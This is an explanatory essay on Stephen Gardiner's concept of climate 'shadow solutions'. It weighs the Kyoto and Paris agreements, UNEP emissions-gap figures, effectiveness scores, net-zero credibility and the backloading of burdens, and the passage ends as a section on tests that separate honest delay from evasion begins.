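# How to tell shadow solutions from genuine commitments in risk governance

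## What is a shadow solution?

A shadow solution is a proposal or agreement that its makers present as addressing a serious long-term problem but that mainly serves the limited concerns of those with power over policy. The term comes from the climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner. In *We Never Had Paris* (2026), he applies it to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord under which each country sets its own emissions pledge. He imagines a generation of leaders who accept a climate deal that is good only for vested interests, the status quo and their own constituents, and then announce it as a victory for humanity. A genuine commitment, by contrast, addresses the problem it names and makes the parties to it act differently than they otherwise would.

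A shadow solution and a genuine commitment can look identical on the day of signing. In 2001, after talks in Bonn had rescued the Kyoto Protocol (the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for rich countries), the European Union's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said that the delegates could now go home and look their children in the eye. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, used almost the same words in Paris in 2015. When a reporter asked in 2008 whether Kyoto had worked, the head of the UN climate secretariat replied that in terms of emission reductions, the answer would be no.

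### The perfect moral storm

Gardiner attributes this pattern to what he calls a perfect moral storm. He took the image from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat caught at sea when several storms met. In the moral version, several difficulties converge, and each tempts people to act badly and makes the others worse.

One difficulty is global, because greenhouse gases affect the climate everywhere, wherever they come from, and no world government exists to limit them. Economists and political scientists usually describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Every country would rather all countries cut emissions than none, but each does better by not cutting, whatever the others do. There is also an ecological difficulty, since much of the damage falls on other species, and a theoretical one, since existing theories are weak on scientific uncertainty, justice between generations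 and the value of nature. Gardiner's 2006 article *A Perfect Moral Storm* includes only the global, intergenerational and theoretical difficulties. He names the ecological one separately in later work.

The argument depends mainly on the intergenerational storm, which Gardiner explains with a deliberately simple model. In the model, a sequence of groups never overlap in time. Each group cares only about what happens in its own period, and can affect later groups but not earlier ones. Each can do something that brings it a modest benefit but severely harms later groups.

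Suppose the activity gives each group a benefit *b* and imposes a cost *c* on every later group, with *c* much larger than *b*. If all groups engage in it, group *n* ends with *b* − (*n* − 1)*c*. If all refrain, every group ends with zero. Every group but the first would therefore prefer general restraint. But by the time a group chooses, earlier groups have already imposed their costs on it, and going ahead can only add *b* to its total. So each group goes ahead, and the costs are greatest for the most distant groups. Gardiner calls this intergenerational buck-passing, which means taking benefits now and leaving the costs to people who come later.

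He argues in the 2006 article that this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can escape by agreeing to punish defectors, because they exist at the same time and also deal with each other on trade and security. Groups that never coexist cannot bargain or retaliate. The first group also gains nothing from cooperating, which removes the next group's reason to cooperate, and so on for each later group.

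The model describes no actual case exactly, because real generations overlap and most people care about their grandchildren. Gardiner accepts this and says that real problems show the pattern in impure forms. Climate change fits fairly well because its effects lag far behind its causes. He cites an estimate from the UN's climate science panel that between 15 and 40 percent of a pulse of carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a thousand years. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, a reply to commentators, Gardiner lists other plausible cases, including nuclear waste, soil erosion, financial deregulation and artificial intelligence, but does not argue for each one.

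The pattern can arise even when people aren't selfish. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner separates three possible drivers. A generation might be ruthless and care only about itself, or shallow and wrong about what is good for it. Or it might care sincerely about the future while its institutions, such as markets and governments with elections every three to five years, have no way to register that concern. Gardiner thinks the third driver matters most in the climate case, though he concedes that how much people really care about the future is an empirical question.

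Shahar and Schmidtz (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Never Had Paris*, accept much of the diagnosis but object to the storm image. They argue that a perfect storm is a freak event, whereas global diplomacy routinely fails on hard problems. Gardiner answers that he has dropped the word "unusual" from his definition and regards buck-passing as a standing threat in human affairs. The exchange does not rule out the rival explanation that an agreement is weak simply because nearly two hundred governments with different interests could agree on nothing stronger.

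### Moral corruption and pandering

People who pass burdens to the future have a reason not to notice that they are doing so. Gardiner calls the result moral corruption, meaning distorted ways of thinking and talking that hide wrongdoing from those who benefit from it. The 2006 article lists eight forms: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. Shadow solutions are a kind of pandering because they offer the present generation the deal it wants and let it believe it has done right by its descendants.

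"Corruption" sounds like an accusation against particular people, and some readers have taken it that way. The philosopher Christopher Preston worried that the charge would offend well-meaning scientists who study geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. In *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2013) replied that he is mainly concerned with public discourse and how to protect it, and that individuals' good intentions may make little difference in a setting prone to corruption.

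### Three problems under one name

The theory's central observation is that "solving climate change" can mean at least three things to the governments in a negotiation.

In the stewardship version, each government protects all its citizens, present and future, without a time limit. This is the stated purpose of treaties. For example, the 1992 UN climate convention commits its parties to protect the climate "for present and future generations".

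In the generational version, each government looks after the people alive now, or perhaps only the older and more powerful among them, and counts only the benefits and burdens they will experience in their lifetimes. In the elite version, political and economic leaders pursue their own interests over the next few elections or business cycles.

These are all real problems of cooperation, and governments can make real progress on any of them, but the policies that solve them differ. Someone who wants to protect people now in late middle age has good reason to favour forty-year adaptation plans, military spending and perhaps solar geoengineering, and much less reason to pay for deep emissions cuts whose main effect comes after 2100. A treaty built for those people may involve hard bargaining and considerable expense, and it may even do what its makers needed, but it is a shadow solution if they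 present it as stewardship.

So even when governments reach an agreement and carry it out, that does not show which problem they were working on. Gardiner also makes this point against two colleagues in game theory, who had compared weak climate action to hunting hare, a poor but stable outcome that countries would like to leave for a better one. He replied that if governments are biased towards the present, weak action may already be the outcome they like best.

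### From Kyoto to Paris

Gardiner developed the idea over two decades, mostly by criticising agreements as they appeared. His *The Global Warming Tragedy and the Dangerous Illusion of the Kyoto Protocol* (2004) challenged the celebrations of 2001. He thought Kyoto was much too weak, although many critics called it too demanding. At best, he thought, it was a prudent wait-and-see policy for the present generation, narrowly defined, since cheap measures that slow warming without stopping it make sense for people who expect to live another twenty to forty years. At worst, he wrote, it was a sham that achieved only a comfortable illusion of progress.

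The 2006 article put this into the storm framework without using the term "shadow solution". It describes generations that negotiate "weak and largely substanceless global accords" and herald them as great achievements while exploiting their position in time. In an endnote, Gardiner distinguishes a version of the climate problem that concerns all future citizens from one that concerns only current citizens, and warns that success on the version for current citizens is no evidence of interest in the other. Gardiner's 2011 book, also called *A Perfect Moral Storm*, added the elite version and used the term "shadow solutions". Gardiner (2013) defined them more briefly for general readers as agreements that "pay lip service to wider ideals" but deliver little of substance. *We Never Had Paris* extends the charge from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement and repeats the book's prediction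 that shadow solutions will grow more substantial as a threat worsens.

To judge Paris, Gardiner went back to four criteria for a defensible climate regime that he had drawn up in the Kyoto article, and which he considers not at all utopian:

- Ambition: a global cap on emissions, tighter than Kyoto's, that falls explicitly over time.
- Universality: all countries belong to the regime, and almost all accept restrictions.
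- Compliance: no opt-out clauses, no chance to renegotiate future commitments on the strength of past failures, and links to other matters that states care about, such as trade and security.
- Fairness: an equitable division of the benefits and burdens of the transition, and responsibility for the harm that it comes too late to prevent.

He concludes that the Paris Agreement falls short on all four criteria, which the UN Environment Programme disputes. The criteria describe what a good climate treaty would contain. They are not enough on their own to tell whether a treaty that falls short is a shadow solution, since an honest effort can also fall short.

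### Honest failure and open inaction

Open inaction is the easier case to distinguish from a shadow solution. When President George W. Bush took the United States out of Kyoto in 2001, he left the problem unsolved, but nobody could mistake the withdrawal for a solution. People do mistake a shadow solution for a real one, so the public relaxes and negotiators spend years maintaining it. This is why Gardiner thought the illusion created by Kyoto was itself a substantial obstacle to progress.

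A shadow solution can be hard to tell from an honest attempt that fails. One test is to ask what would have happened if everything had gone as planned. An honest attempt would have dealt with the problem, or a real part of it, if the technology had worked or the money had arrived, whereas a shadow solution leaves most of the problem in place even when everyone keeps to its terms. On Gardiner's account, the Paris Agreement began in that position. Analyses made just before the agreement suggested that the first pledges, even if fully honoured, would lead to between 2.6 and 3.6°C of warming, against a stated goal of well below 2°C.

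But failing the test does not prove that an agreement is a shadow solution, because an honest first step would fail it too. In a 2004 endnote, Gardiner considers two other explanations of Kyoto: that the ratifying countries had misidentified the problem, or that they saw the treaty as a necessary first step. He calls the former unlikely and responds to the latter by asking why nobody showed greater urgency. That reply is weak, since domestic constraints can also keep a government from showing urgency. In 2026 he gives a stronger reply, that after thirty years negotiators cannot go on defending every agreement as a first step. This reply depends on a sequence of agreements, so it gives little help in judging the first agreement in a new field.

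Motive does not distinguish shadow solutions from genuine commitments either. Gardiner's definition depends on whose concerns a proposal addresses, and the people behind the proposal may be sincere. He quotes the UN special rapporteur on climate change, Elisa Morgera, who suspects that a generation of negotiators acting in good faith helped to lock in an ineffective approach. Hourdequin (2026), in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, offers a psychological explanation. She writes that some people hide inaction on purpose, but others are morally ambivalent. They value both a stable climate and the comforts and institutions that threaten it, and they repeatedly resolve the conflict in favour of the status quo. If she is right, a minister's sincerity is poor evidence of whether a treaty is a genuine commitment.

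### Five possible warning signs

That leaves the design of the instrument. An instrument here is any treaty, law, pledge, code or company policy that its makers intend to govern a risk. An indicator is an observable feature of an instrument that is more common in shadow solutions than in genuine commitments. *We Never Had Paris* suggests five candidate indicators.

- Postponed burdens: the instrument schedules most of its costs late, often after its makers have left office. Gardiner complains that Paris deferred most of the important decisions, and he distrusts net-zero pledges that fall due in thirty or forty years.
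- Vague targets: nobody can say exactly what would count as breaking the promise. National pledges under Paris use different baseline years, and countries need not justify their share by any common standard.
- Missing verification or enforcement: no outsider checks whether parties keep the promise, or nothing happens when they break it. Gardiner writes mainly about enforcement, and notes that parties to Paris may revise their pledges as they see fit, face no meaningful penalty for missing them and can leave after a short wait.
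- Costless signals: joining brings credit and demands little, so an insincere party would join as readily as a sincere one. Gardiner quotes the political scientist Robert Keohane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer, who argued that the reputational gain from adhering to Paris exceeded the modest cost. He also points out that the European Union's Kyoto target leaned on cuts that Germany and Britain had already made or begun.
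- Reviews that never bind: the parties assess their progress at intervals, but the result changes nothing that any of them must do. The five-yearly "global stocktake" under Paris measures only collective progress, and the agreement's separate compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Gardiner runs these two bodies together, but his objection applies to both.

Gardiner does not offer this list. It is a working tool that gathers criticisms from across his article, and nobody has validated it as a scale. It is also weak because every item comes from one critic's account of agreements he had already judged to be failures. Successful agreements may postpone burdens and soften their language just as often, and if they do, these features cannot help distinguish shadow solutions from genuine commitments.

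## What should an agreement's results be measured against?

Testing the five indicators requires sorting past agreements into genuine commitments and shadow solutions without using the indicators. Otherwise the test is circular, since an agreement with weak enforcement would count as a shadow solution because its enforcement is weak. The sorting has to be based on results. People who argue about the Paris Agreement judge its results by at least six standards, often without saying which one they are using. The agreement meets some of these standards and fails others.

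### Six possible standards

The most lenient standard is that the agreement exists. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, as Taipei Times (2025) recalls, the British prime minister David Cameron wrote that "Our grandchildren will see we did our duty", although the agreement had not yet taken effect. The Stockholm Environment Institute's commentary *The Paris Agreement’s weakness is also its strength* argues more carefully that without the agreement, governments would have no way to assess their progress together and no structure for planning the next steps, so "we would have to invent it". That may be true, but existing and holding meetings does not distinguish a genuine commitment from a shadow solution, which does both.

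Others ask whether the goal is still possible. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly estimate of the "emissions gap", the difference between the emissions expected under national pledges and the level the Paris goals require. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) still described holding warming to 1.5°C by 2100 as possible. In October 2026, UNEP gave up on reaching 1.5°C with little or no overshoot and adopted a new benchmark, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. According to UNEP figures reproduced by the climate blog Desdemona Despair in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under the new benchmark and would have been 25 billion under the old one.

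Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, warned that the gap shrank only when the benchmark got worse, so the smaller gap is not a sign of progress. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, told Argus Media that the goal remains 1.5°C but must now be "approached from above". A goal can stay possible for a very long time if analysts may keep redrawing the route to it, but each new route leaves more of the work to later generations. The current one requires people to remove roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure that they can.

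A third standard is whether anything has improved. *Taipei Times* defends Paris this way, arguing that it looks like a failure only to people who are "fixated on the end goal rather than the journey". This standard is too easy to meet, because something has nearly always improved. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, and a defender of Paris can cite them even though 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

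Compliance can be a misleading measure under Paris because each government sets its own target. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that Turkey and Russia were on course to cut emissions faster than they had pledged, while Britain and Canada were on course to miss their targets. Few people would conclude that Turkey and Russia had made the more serious commitments. Rogelj observes that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would deliver anyway. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance may only show that a treaty requires little.

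A better standard is whether the parties behave differently than they would have without the agreement. This is half of what makes a commitment genuine. But even a tiny difference would meet this standard, and nobody can observe what the parties would otherwise have done.

The last candidate is the agreement's own stated objective. Gardiner prefers this standard, and compares the defenders of Paris to a sports coach who announces before the season that his team is unstoppable, loses nearly every game, and then claims credit for beating a couple of weak opponents. This standard holds negotiators to what they announced. It is less useful for finding out what the agreement did, since a recession or a fall in the price of solar panels could achieve the objective without the treaty's help, and an economic boom could cause a serious treaty to miss its objective. Negotiators can also choose an easy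 objective. Kyoto's target for rich countries was an average cut of 5 percent below 1990 levels, which they could achieve while global emissions rose substantially.

### The Helm and Sprinz score

Looking only at changed behaviour ignores how much change the problem required, and looking only at the objective ignores what caused the result. Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz, who studied treaties on European air pollution, proposed a score in 2000 that takes both into account:

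effectiveness = (actual performance − no-agreement performance) ÷ (best collective performance − no-agreement performance)

The score is the difference the agreement made divided by the largest difference it could usefully have made, which would have brought about the "best collective performance", meaning the best outcome for all the parties taken together. A score of 0 means that the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means that it achieved this best outcome.

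Suppose countries would have cut emissions by 20 units without a treaty. They sign one with a target of 30 and cut by exactly 30, but the best collective outcome was a cut of 80. Compliance is perfect, but the score is (30 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or about 0.17.

This measure fits the definition of a genuine commitment quite well, since the numerator shows whether the parties acted differently and the denominator accounts for the size of the problem. But the result depends on whose welfare the analyst includes in the "best" outcome. If the analyst counts only the damage that people now in middle age will live to see, the best cut might be 35 units instead of 80, and the same treaty would score 10/15, or 0.67. An analyst with the same narrow concerns as the makers of a shadow solution would therefore give the treaty a good mark. A test for stewardship has to give significant weight to the welfare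 of later generations.

The score also has no natural cut-off, and because it measures results only, a low score cannot separate a sham from an honest failure.

### Estimating the no-agreement path

In the worked example, the figure of 20 was simply given. If countries would have cut by only 10 units without the treaty, the score rises to 20/70, or 0.29. If they would have cut by 28, it falls to 2/52, or 0.04. The observed facts are the same in both cases, a target of 30 that the parties met.

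For Paris this figure is unusually hard to estimate. Nearly every country joined, so there are no similar countries outside the agreement for comparison. The United States has left twice, but under a president who was also dismantling domestic climate policy, so the effect of leaving can't be separated from the effect of those changes. Governments also tend to promise what they already intend to do. And effects cross borders. Cheap solar panels cut emissions in countries regardless of what they have signed, and Paris may have caused part of the fall in panel prices.

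The difference between a 2015 projection and what happened includes the forecasters' mistakes as well as any effect of the treaty, so an analyst can't credit the agreement with all of it. UNEP's 2026 summary, as Desdemona Despair reproduces it, notes that wind and solar power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since Paris, and that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago.

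Modellers sometimes compare an agreement's results with a world that has no climate policy. SEI cites studies that find warming to date would have been higher in such a world, and adds that even by this comparison the Paris Agreement's effect is "only moderate". The comparison probably overstates that effect, because many countries had climate policies before 2015 and would have kept some of them. Researchers have also estimated what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

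### The dispute over falling warming projections

In 2025 UNEP added a defence of the Paris Agreement to its yearly report. UNEP said it was wrong to treat inadequate climate action as a failure of the agreement, called it "indisputable" that Paris had been a pivotal driving force, and gave four reasons.

- Projected warming has fallen. Policies in place when governments adopted Paris would have led to just below 4°C this century, according to Tandon and Keating's account of the report, against 2.8°C under the policies of 2025.
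- Countries have made net-zero pledges. If every country kept these as well as its nearer targets, projected warming would fall from 2.3°C to 1.9°C.
- Governments have built up climate laws, policies and institutions.
- Renewable energy has spread faster, and its costs have plummeted.

The argument depends mostly on the first reason, but the starting point for that reason is uncertain. UNEP's key messages give the projection at the time of adoption as 3 to 3.5°C, without naming the scenario. Depending on which figure is right, the fall to 2.8°C is between 0.2°C and more than 1°C. UNEP's projections fell by 0.3°C between 2024 and 2025, and UNEP attributed a third of that fall to methodological updates.

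Projected warming stopped falling in the 2026 report. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges in full, and Rogelj gives the best-case figure. The table compares these with UNEP's earlier projections of warming this century.

| Scenario | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
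| Countries keep their pledges | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |
| Countries also reach net zero | 1.9°C | 1.9°C | 2.1°C |

Gardiner replied to the 2025 defence before these new figures appeared. He answered three of UNEP's reasons briefly, arguing that net-zero pledges are long-term and voluntary, that economic growth is swamping the gains from cleaner energy, and that the institutions UNEP praised have taken up enormous amounts of time and obstructed progress. He spent longer on the falling projections.

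#### Probability thresholds

Warming has a 66 percent chance of staying below UNEP's headline figures, which leaves a one-in-three chance of exceeding them. Gardiner points out that, on the 2025 figures, current policies left a 10 percent chance of passing 3.3°C, with an error bar reaching 4.6°C. He considers that risk irresponsible, and praises UNEP for adding the 90 percent figures to its main graph.

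He is right about the danger, and his point counts against the claim that the world is nearly on track. But it is consistent with the claim that Paris reduced the danger. If the whole range of likely outcomes has moved down since 2015, the 90 percent figure has moved down too.

A related complaint has held up better. Gardiner objects that UNEP's graphs present current policies as the worst case, although governments can reverse them. Within months the projections for pledges and for the best case had both risen, which Rogelj attributes mainly to policy rollbacks in the United States. Part of the rise is an accounting effect of removing the American pledges. Climate Action Tracker had already removed them from its own figures a year earlier, and its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts the effect at 0.06 to 0.07°C. UNEP's projection for current policies did not change, so the reversal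 has so far appeared mostly in what countries have promised.

#### Baselines

One of Gardiner's two arguments about baselines is that failure should be measured against the overall objective. The latest pledges fail by that measure, according to UNEP's figures. They would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, but the new 1.5°C benchmark requires 45 percent, and even staying below 2°C requires 24 percent.

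He also argues that some improvement is no evidence against his theory, because he predicted it. His 2011 book included a simple model of rich and powerful generations taking turns in control. In the model, climate action is very weak until 2009 and better but still modest until 2029. After that, emissions cuts improve again, but the main effort goes into adaptation, military spending and geoengineering research. A defender of Paris therefore has to show progress of the right kind, and enough of it to make Gardiner's explanation implausible.

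This reasoning is valid, since an observation that two theories both predict cannot decide between them. But Gardiner also presents his theory as a bold hypothesis that events could have falsified, and he never states how much progress would falsify it. A Helm and Sprinz score that counted the interests of future people could supply a number, if anyone could agree on what would have happened without the agreement.

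#### Attribution

Projections fell after Paris, but that does not show that they fell because of it, and UNEP's four reasons do not justify the word "indisputable". Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year afterwards, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). These figures fit both a defender's claim that Paris caused the slowdown and a sceptic's claim that Chinese solar factories did.

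Gardiner's evidence on attribution is weaker than his argument. He cites UNEP's 2019 description of 2009 to 2019 as a "lost decade". Emissions at the end of it were roughly what UNEP had projected in 2009 under business as usual, which looks like a Helm and Sprinz score of zero. But faster economic growth than UNEP expected could have hidden a real effect of policy. The period is also too early to judge Paris, which governments adopted in 2015 to deal with emissions after 2020. The lost decade is mainly evidence against Kyoto and the voluntary pledges countries made at Copenhagen in 2009.

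He also demands proof that Paris caused projections to fall before he will credit it, but he asks for no such proof when he calls it a failure because the world is missing its goals. Paris is only one cause of either result. He can fairly answer that the leaders who announced a "monumental success" invited the comparison. That justifies judging their announcement by the outcome, but the outcome doesn't show how much difference the agreement made.

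The score depends heavily on what would have happened without the agreement, as a rough calculation shows. It can use projected warming in place of emissions cuts, with 2.8°C as actual performance and 1.8°C as a reading of the "well below 2°C" promised in Paris. If warming would have reached 3.9°C without the agreement, Paris gets credit for the entire fall and scores 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. If half of that fall would have happened anyway, it scores 0.35. If the path without Paris led to 3.0°C, it scores 0.17, and if cheap technology and domestic politics would have brought projections down to 2.8°C regardless, it scores zero. All four scores are illustrations, since 2.8°C is itself a forecast. But even the most generous assumption gives Paris a score of only about half. This strongly supports Gardiner's claim that the agreement falls far short of its purpose, but gives much weaker support if he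 means that it changed almost nothing.

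## When does postponing the burden show evasion?

Backloading, the first of the five indicators, means postponing most of an instrument's burden. Gardiner's "back-loaded goods" are projects with burdens now and benefits later, whereas a backloaded promise brings credit now and the burden later.

Because most instruments include a schedule, a simple fraction can measure backloading:

burden share = burden due while the promisers are still in charge ÷ total burden promised

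Suppose a country promises to reach zero emissions in 30 years, and each of its governments lasts five years. If it cuts emissions evenly, the government that made the promise has to carry out a sixth of the cut. If the country holds emissions flat for 20 years and then cuts them to zero in ten, that government and the next three cut nothing. The fifth and sixth governments have to carry out the whole cut, at three times the yearly pace of the even schedule.

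Both paths meet the same final target, but the delayed path causes more warming. On the even path, emissions average half of today's rate for 30 years, for a total of 15 years' worth at today's rate. The delayed path totals 25 years' worth, 20 at the full rate and five during the decline. UNEP estimates, in the summary that Desdemona Despair reproduces, that every five years of emissions at current levels adds about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air and raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. If the whole world took the delayed path, the extra ten years' worth would therefore add about 400 billion tonnes and 0.2°C.

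The burden share is a rough measure, not an established statistic. It is small for any promise that runs much longer than a term of office, so it is more useful to compare it with the share under an even schedule over the same period. It also depends on the unit. Under the even schedule, the first government's share is 17 percent when measured by the reduction in yearly emissions, but about 3 percent when measured by total tonnes avoided, because early cuts have had little time to add up.

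### Why late burdens are suspect

The obvious reason to suspect postponement is that the people who make the promise do not bear the burden. Gardiner quotes Surya Sethi, a former climate negotiator for India, who complained in 2015 that the Paris agreement had put off the hard choices for at least eight years. Eight years is the longest an American president can normally serve.

The other reason is that the successor who bears the burden may prefer to revise the promise. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Kydland and Prescott showed that this can happen even when every policymaker is well-meaning and far-sighted. In their example, the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain. But once people have built them, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A promise never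 to build dams would keep people away if they believed it, but they have no reason to believe it.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan at the start stops being the best choice later. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, *S* measures how well society does, *p*₂ is the later policy, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are people's earlier and later decisions. A policymaker who chooses *p*₂ when the time comes takes *x*₁ as fixed, and so satisfies

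∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0

A policymaker who plans from the start also considers how the expected policy changes what people do beforehand, which adds a term:

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + (∂x₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The two conditions agree only if the added term is zero, which happens when the later policy does not influence earlier decisions or when those decisions make no difference to society.

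The same problem arises in climate policy, with power plants instead of houses. A government announces that all coal plants must close in 20 years, hoping that companies will stop building them. The companies doubt that the closures will happen and keep building. Twenty years later, a different government finds nearly new plants with workers and customers, and letting them run looks like the better choice. Backloading emission cuts makes this more likely, because the later government also faces steeper cuts. Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025) reports UNEP's warning that each year of delay makes the path "steeper, costlier, and more disruptive". UNEP's older benchmark for 1.5°C required cuts of 5.0 percent a year from 2019. The new one requires 5.7 percent a year from 2025, even though it allows more warming.

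Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone shares one fixed goal. A change of government can add a second problem if the new leaders want something else. But the problem Kydland and Prescott describe can arise without bad faith, so postponing the burden is better evidence that a promise will fail than that the people who made it were insincere. Whether they tried to make the promise hard for their successors to abandon might reveal more about their sincerity.

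### What stands behind net-zero pledges

A net-zero pledge is a country's promise to emit, by some date, no more greenhouse gas than it removes from the air. Such pledges covered about 70 percent of global emissions in 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. Japan and South Korea chose 2050, China 2060 and India 2070.

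In 2023, Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues rated the credibility of countries' net-zero pledges in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*. They checked whether each target was legally binding, whether a credible plan supported it, and whether current policies would already reduce the country's emissions over the next decade. They then assigned each target higher, lower or much lower confidence. The European Union met all three conditions and received the higher rating. About 90 percent of the targets were rated lower or much lower. Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023) lists China and the United States as "lower". Only 12 of the 35 net-zero policies were legally binding, according to CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap*.

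Rogelj and colleagues also estimated warming this century under different assumptions about which promises governments keep.

| What governments carry out | Median warming |
|---|---|
| Current policies only | 2.6°C |
| Current policies and higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| The same, plus lower-confidence targets | 2.0°C |
| The same, plus much-lower-confidence targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all pledges for 2030 | 1.7°C |

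Taken at face value, the net-zero targets lower projected warming by 0.7°C, but only 0.2°C of that comes from targets in which the researchers had higher confidence.

These ratings show how much of the promised improvement has little to support it so far. They cannot show that backloaded promises fail more often, because most of the deadlines are still decades away. Backloaded targets were also bound to score worse, since Rogelj and colleagues marked a target down if emissions were not yet set to fall.

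Newer figures show the same dependence on distant promises. In its November 2026 assessment, Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, 2.6°C if governments also meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and 1.9°C if they keep every promise, including net zero. Targets due by 2035 therefore account for 0.1°C of the improvement, and later ones for the other 0.7°C. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since temperatures in 2100 depend heavily on emissions after 2035. But several years of long-term pledging have not lowered the current-policy projection, which was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024. According to Global Issues, UNEP's 2025 assessment found that seven G20 members were on track for their nearer targets, while most members were far from achieving their net-zero pledges.

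A rough calculation can test whether the near-term pledges fall behind an even schedule of cuts. Suppose every net-zero pledge fell due in 2060, which is lenient to countries that chose 2050, and that emissions not covered by a pledge stayed constant. Equal annual cuts from 2025 would then lower global emissions by 10 percent by 2030 and 20 percent by 2035. According to Carbon Brief, the pledges for those years would lower them by 5 to 8 percent and 11 to 15 percent. Governments have therefore promised less than an even share of the cuts by 2035, though the calculation does not show whether they have a good reason.

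### The climate-finance promises

Promises of money to poorer countries are better evidence of whether governments deliver, because one deadline has already passed. At Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries set a goal of providing $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer ones deal with climate change. By 2020, Barack Obama, Gordon Brown and Nicolas Sarkozy had left office, though Angela Merkel had not. According to figures Gardiner cites from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the donors reached the total in 2022.

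Meeting an eleven-year promise two years late is a modest failure, and most of the leaders who paid had not made the promise. The headline total also doesn't show how donors reached it. Gardiner reports that loans, often at market rates, made up about 70 percent of the funding in 2022, and that donors tried to relabel existing aid although they had promised "new and additional" funds. The Green Climate Fund, the largest of the funds, had committed $12.8 billion to projects by 2023 but had paid out only $3.6 billion, or 28 percent.

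At Baku in 2024, governments agreed on a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries and an independent expert group had called for about $1.3 trillion. Gardiner objects that inflation will shrink the sum before it arrives. At 2 percent a year, $300 billion in 2035 would buy what about $240 billion bought in 2024. That loss is small compared with the shortfall from $1.3 trillion, so the promise's size is a more serious problem than its date. Still, negotiators had just seen one distant deadline slip when they chose another eleven years away.

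### Honest reasons for delay

Some burdens should come late. Rogelj and colleagues themselves call it natural to set targets before implementing them, because a target that a country is certain to reach adds no ambition. At least four reasons can justify delay, though each justifies less of it than governments may claim.

The first is that power stations, steel furnaces and ships last for decades, and replacing them when they wear out costs less than scrapping them early. Suppose plants last 30 years and their ages are evenly spread. If owners replace each worn-out plant with a clean one, emissions fall evenly to zero over 30 years, as on the even path in the earlier example, and nobody has to scrap a plant early. On the delayed path, owners spend 20 years replacing worn-out plants with new polluting ones. These make up two-thirds of the fleet by year 20, and nearly all of them have to close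 before they wear out. So slow turnover is a good reason to let existing plants run until they wear out, but not to build more polluting ones.

Cheaper technology is a better argument for waiting, at least for a single country. If the cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions falls by 3 percent a year, a government that waits 20 years pays 46 percent less per tonne. But costs fall partly because people build and buy the technology. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) reports that the boom in wind and solar power has lowered the cost of deploying them. If every country waits, the price may not fall much. Waiting makes the most sense where no workable technology exists yet, and in that case the promiser should be paying for research.

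A government may also wait to learn which methods work before it commits to one. This is often sensible, but in climate policy, carbon dioxide keeps building up during the wait. The case for waiting is also weaker when the government isn't running the trials or collecting the data it says it needs.

Fairness is a different kind of reason for delay, because it concerns who should bear the burden first. Under Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement, developed countries should lead with absolute emissions cuts, while developing countries are encouraged to move towards such cuts over time. India's 2015 pledge limited emissions per unit of economic output instead of total emissions. India defended it by pointing out that its people used 0.6 tonnes of oil equivalent of energy each in 2011, against a world average of 1.88. The Montreal Protocol likewise gave developing countries a ten-year grace period.

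Gardiner accepts that rich countries should carry most of the burden, but he warns of an "unholy alliance" in which today's rich and poor both gain from delay and leave the burden to people not yet born. Fairness can therefore justify a later start for India, but it doesn't excuse delay by rich countries. China is harder to judge because the Paris Agreement treats it as a developing country, although it is the largest emitter, and its original pledge allowed its emissions to grow until 2030.

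### Tests that separate delay from evasion

If a government is postponing a burden in good faith, some of the work should be visible before the main burden arrives. The most direct evidence is a milestone that falls due while the people who made the promise are still in office. It has to require something the government would not have done anyway. A planned rise in emissions can count as a milestone only if the schedule also states when the rise will end and how fast emissions will then fall.

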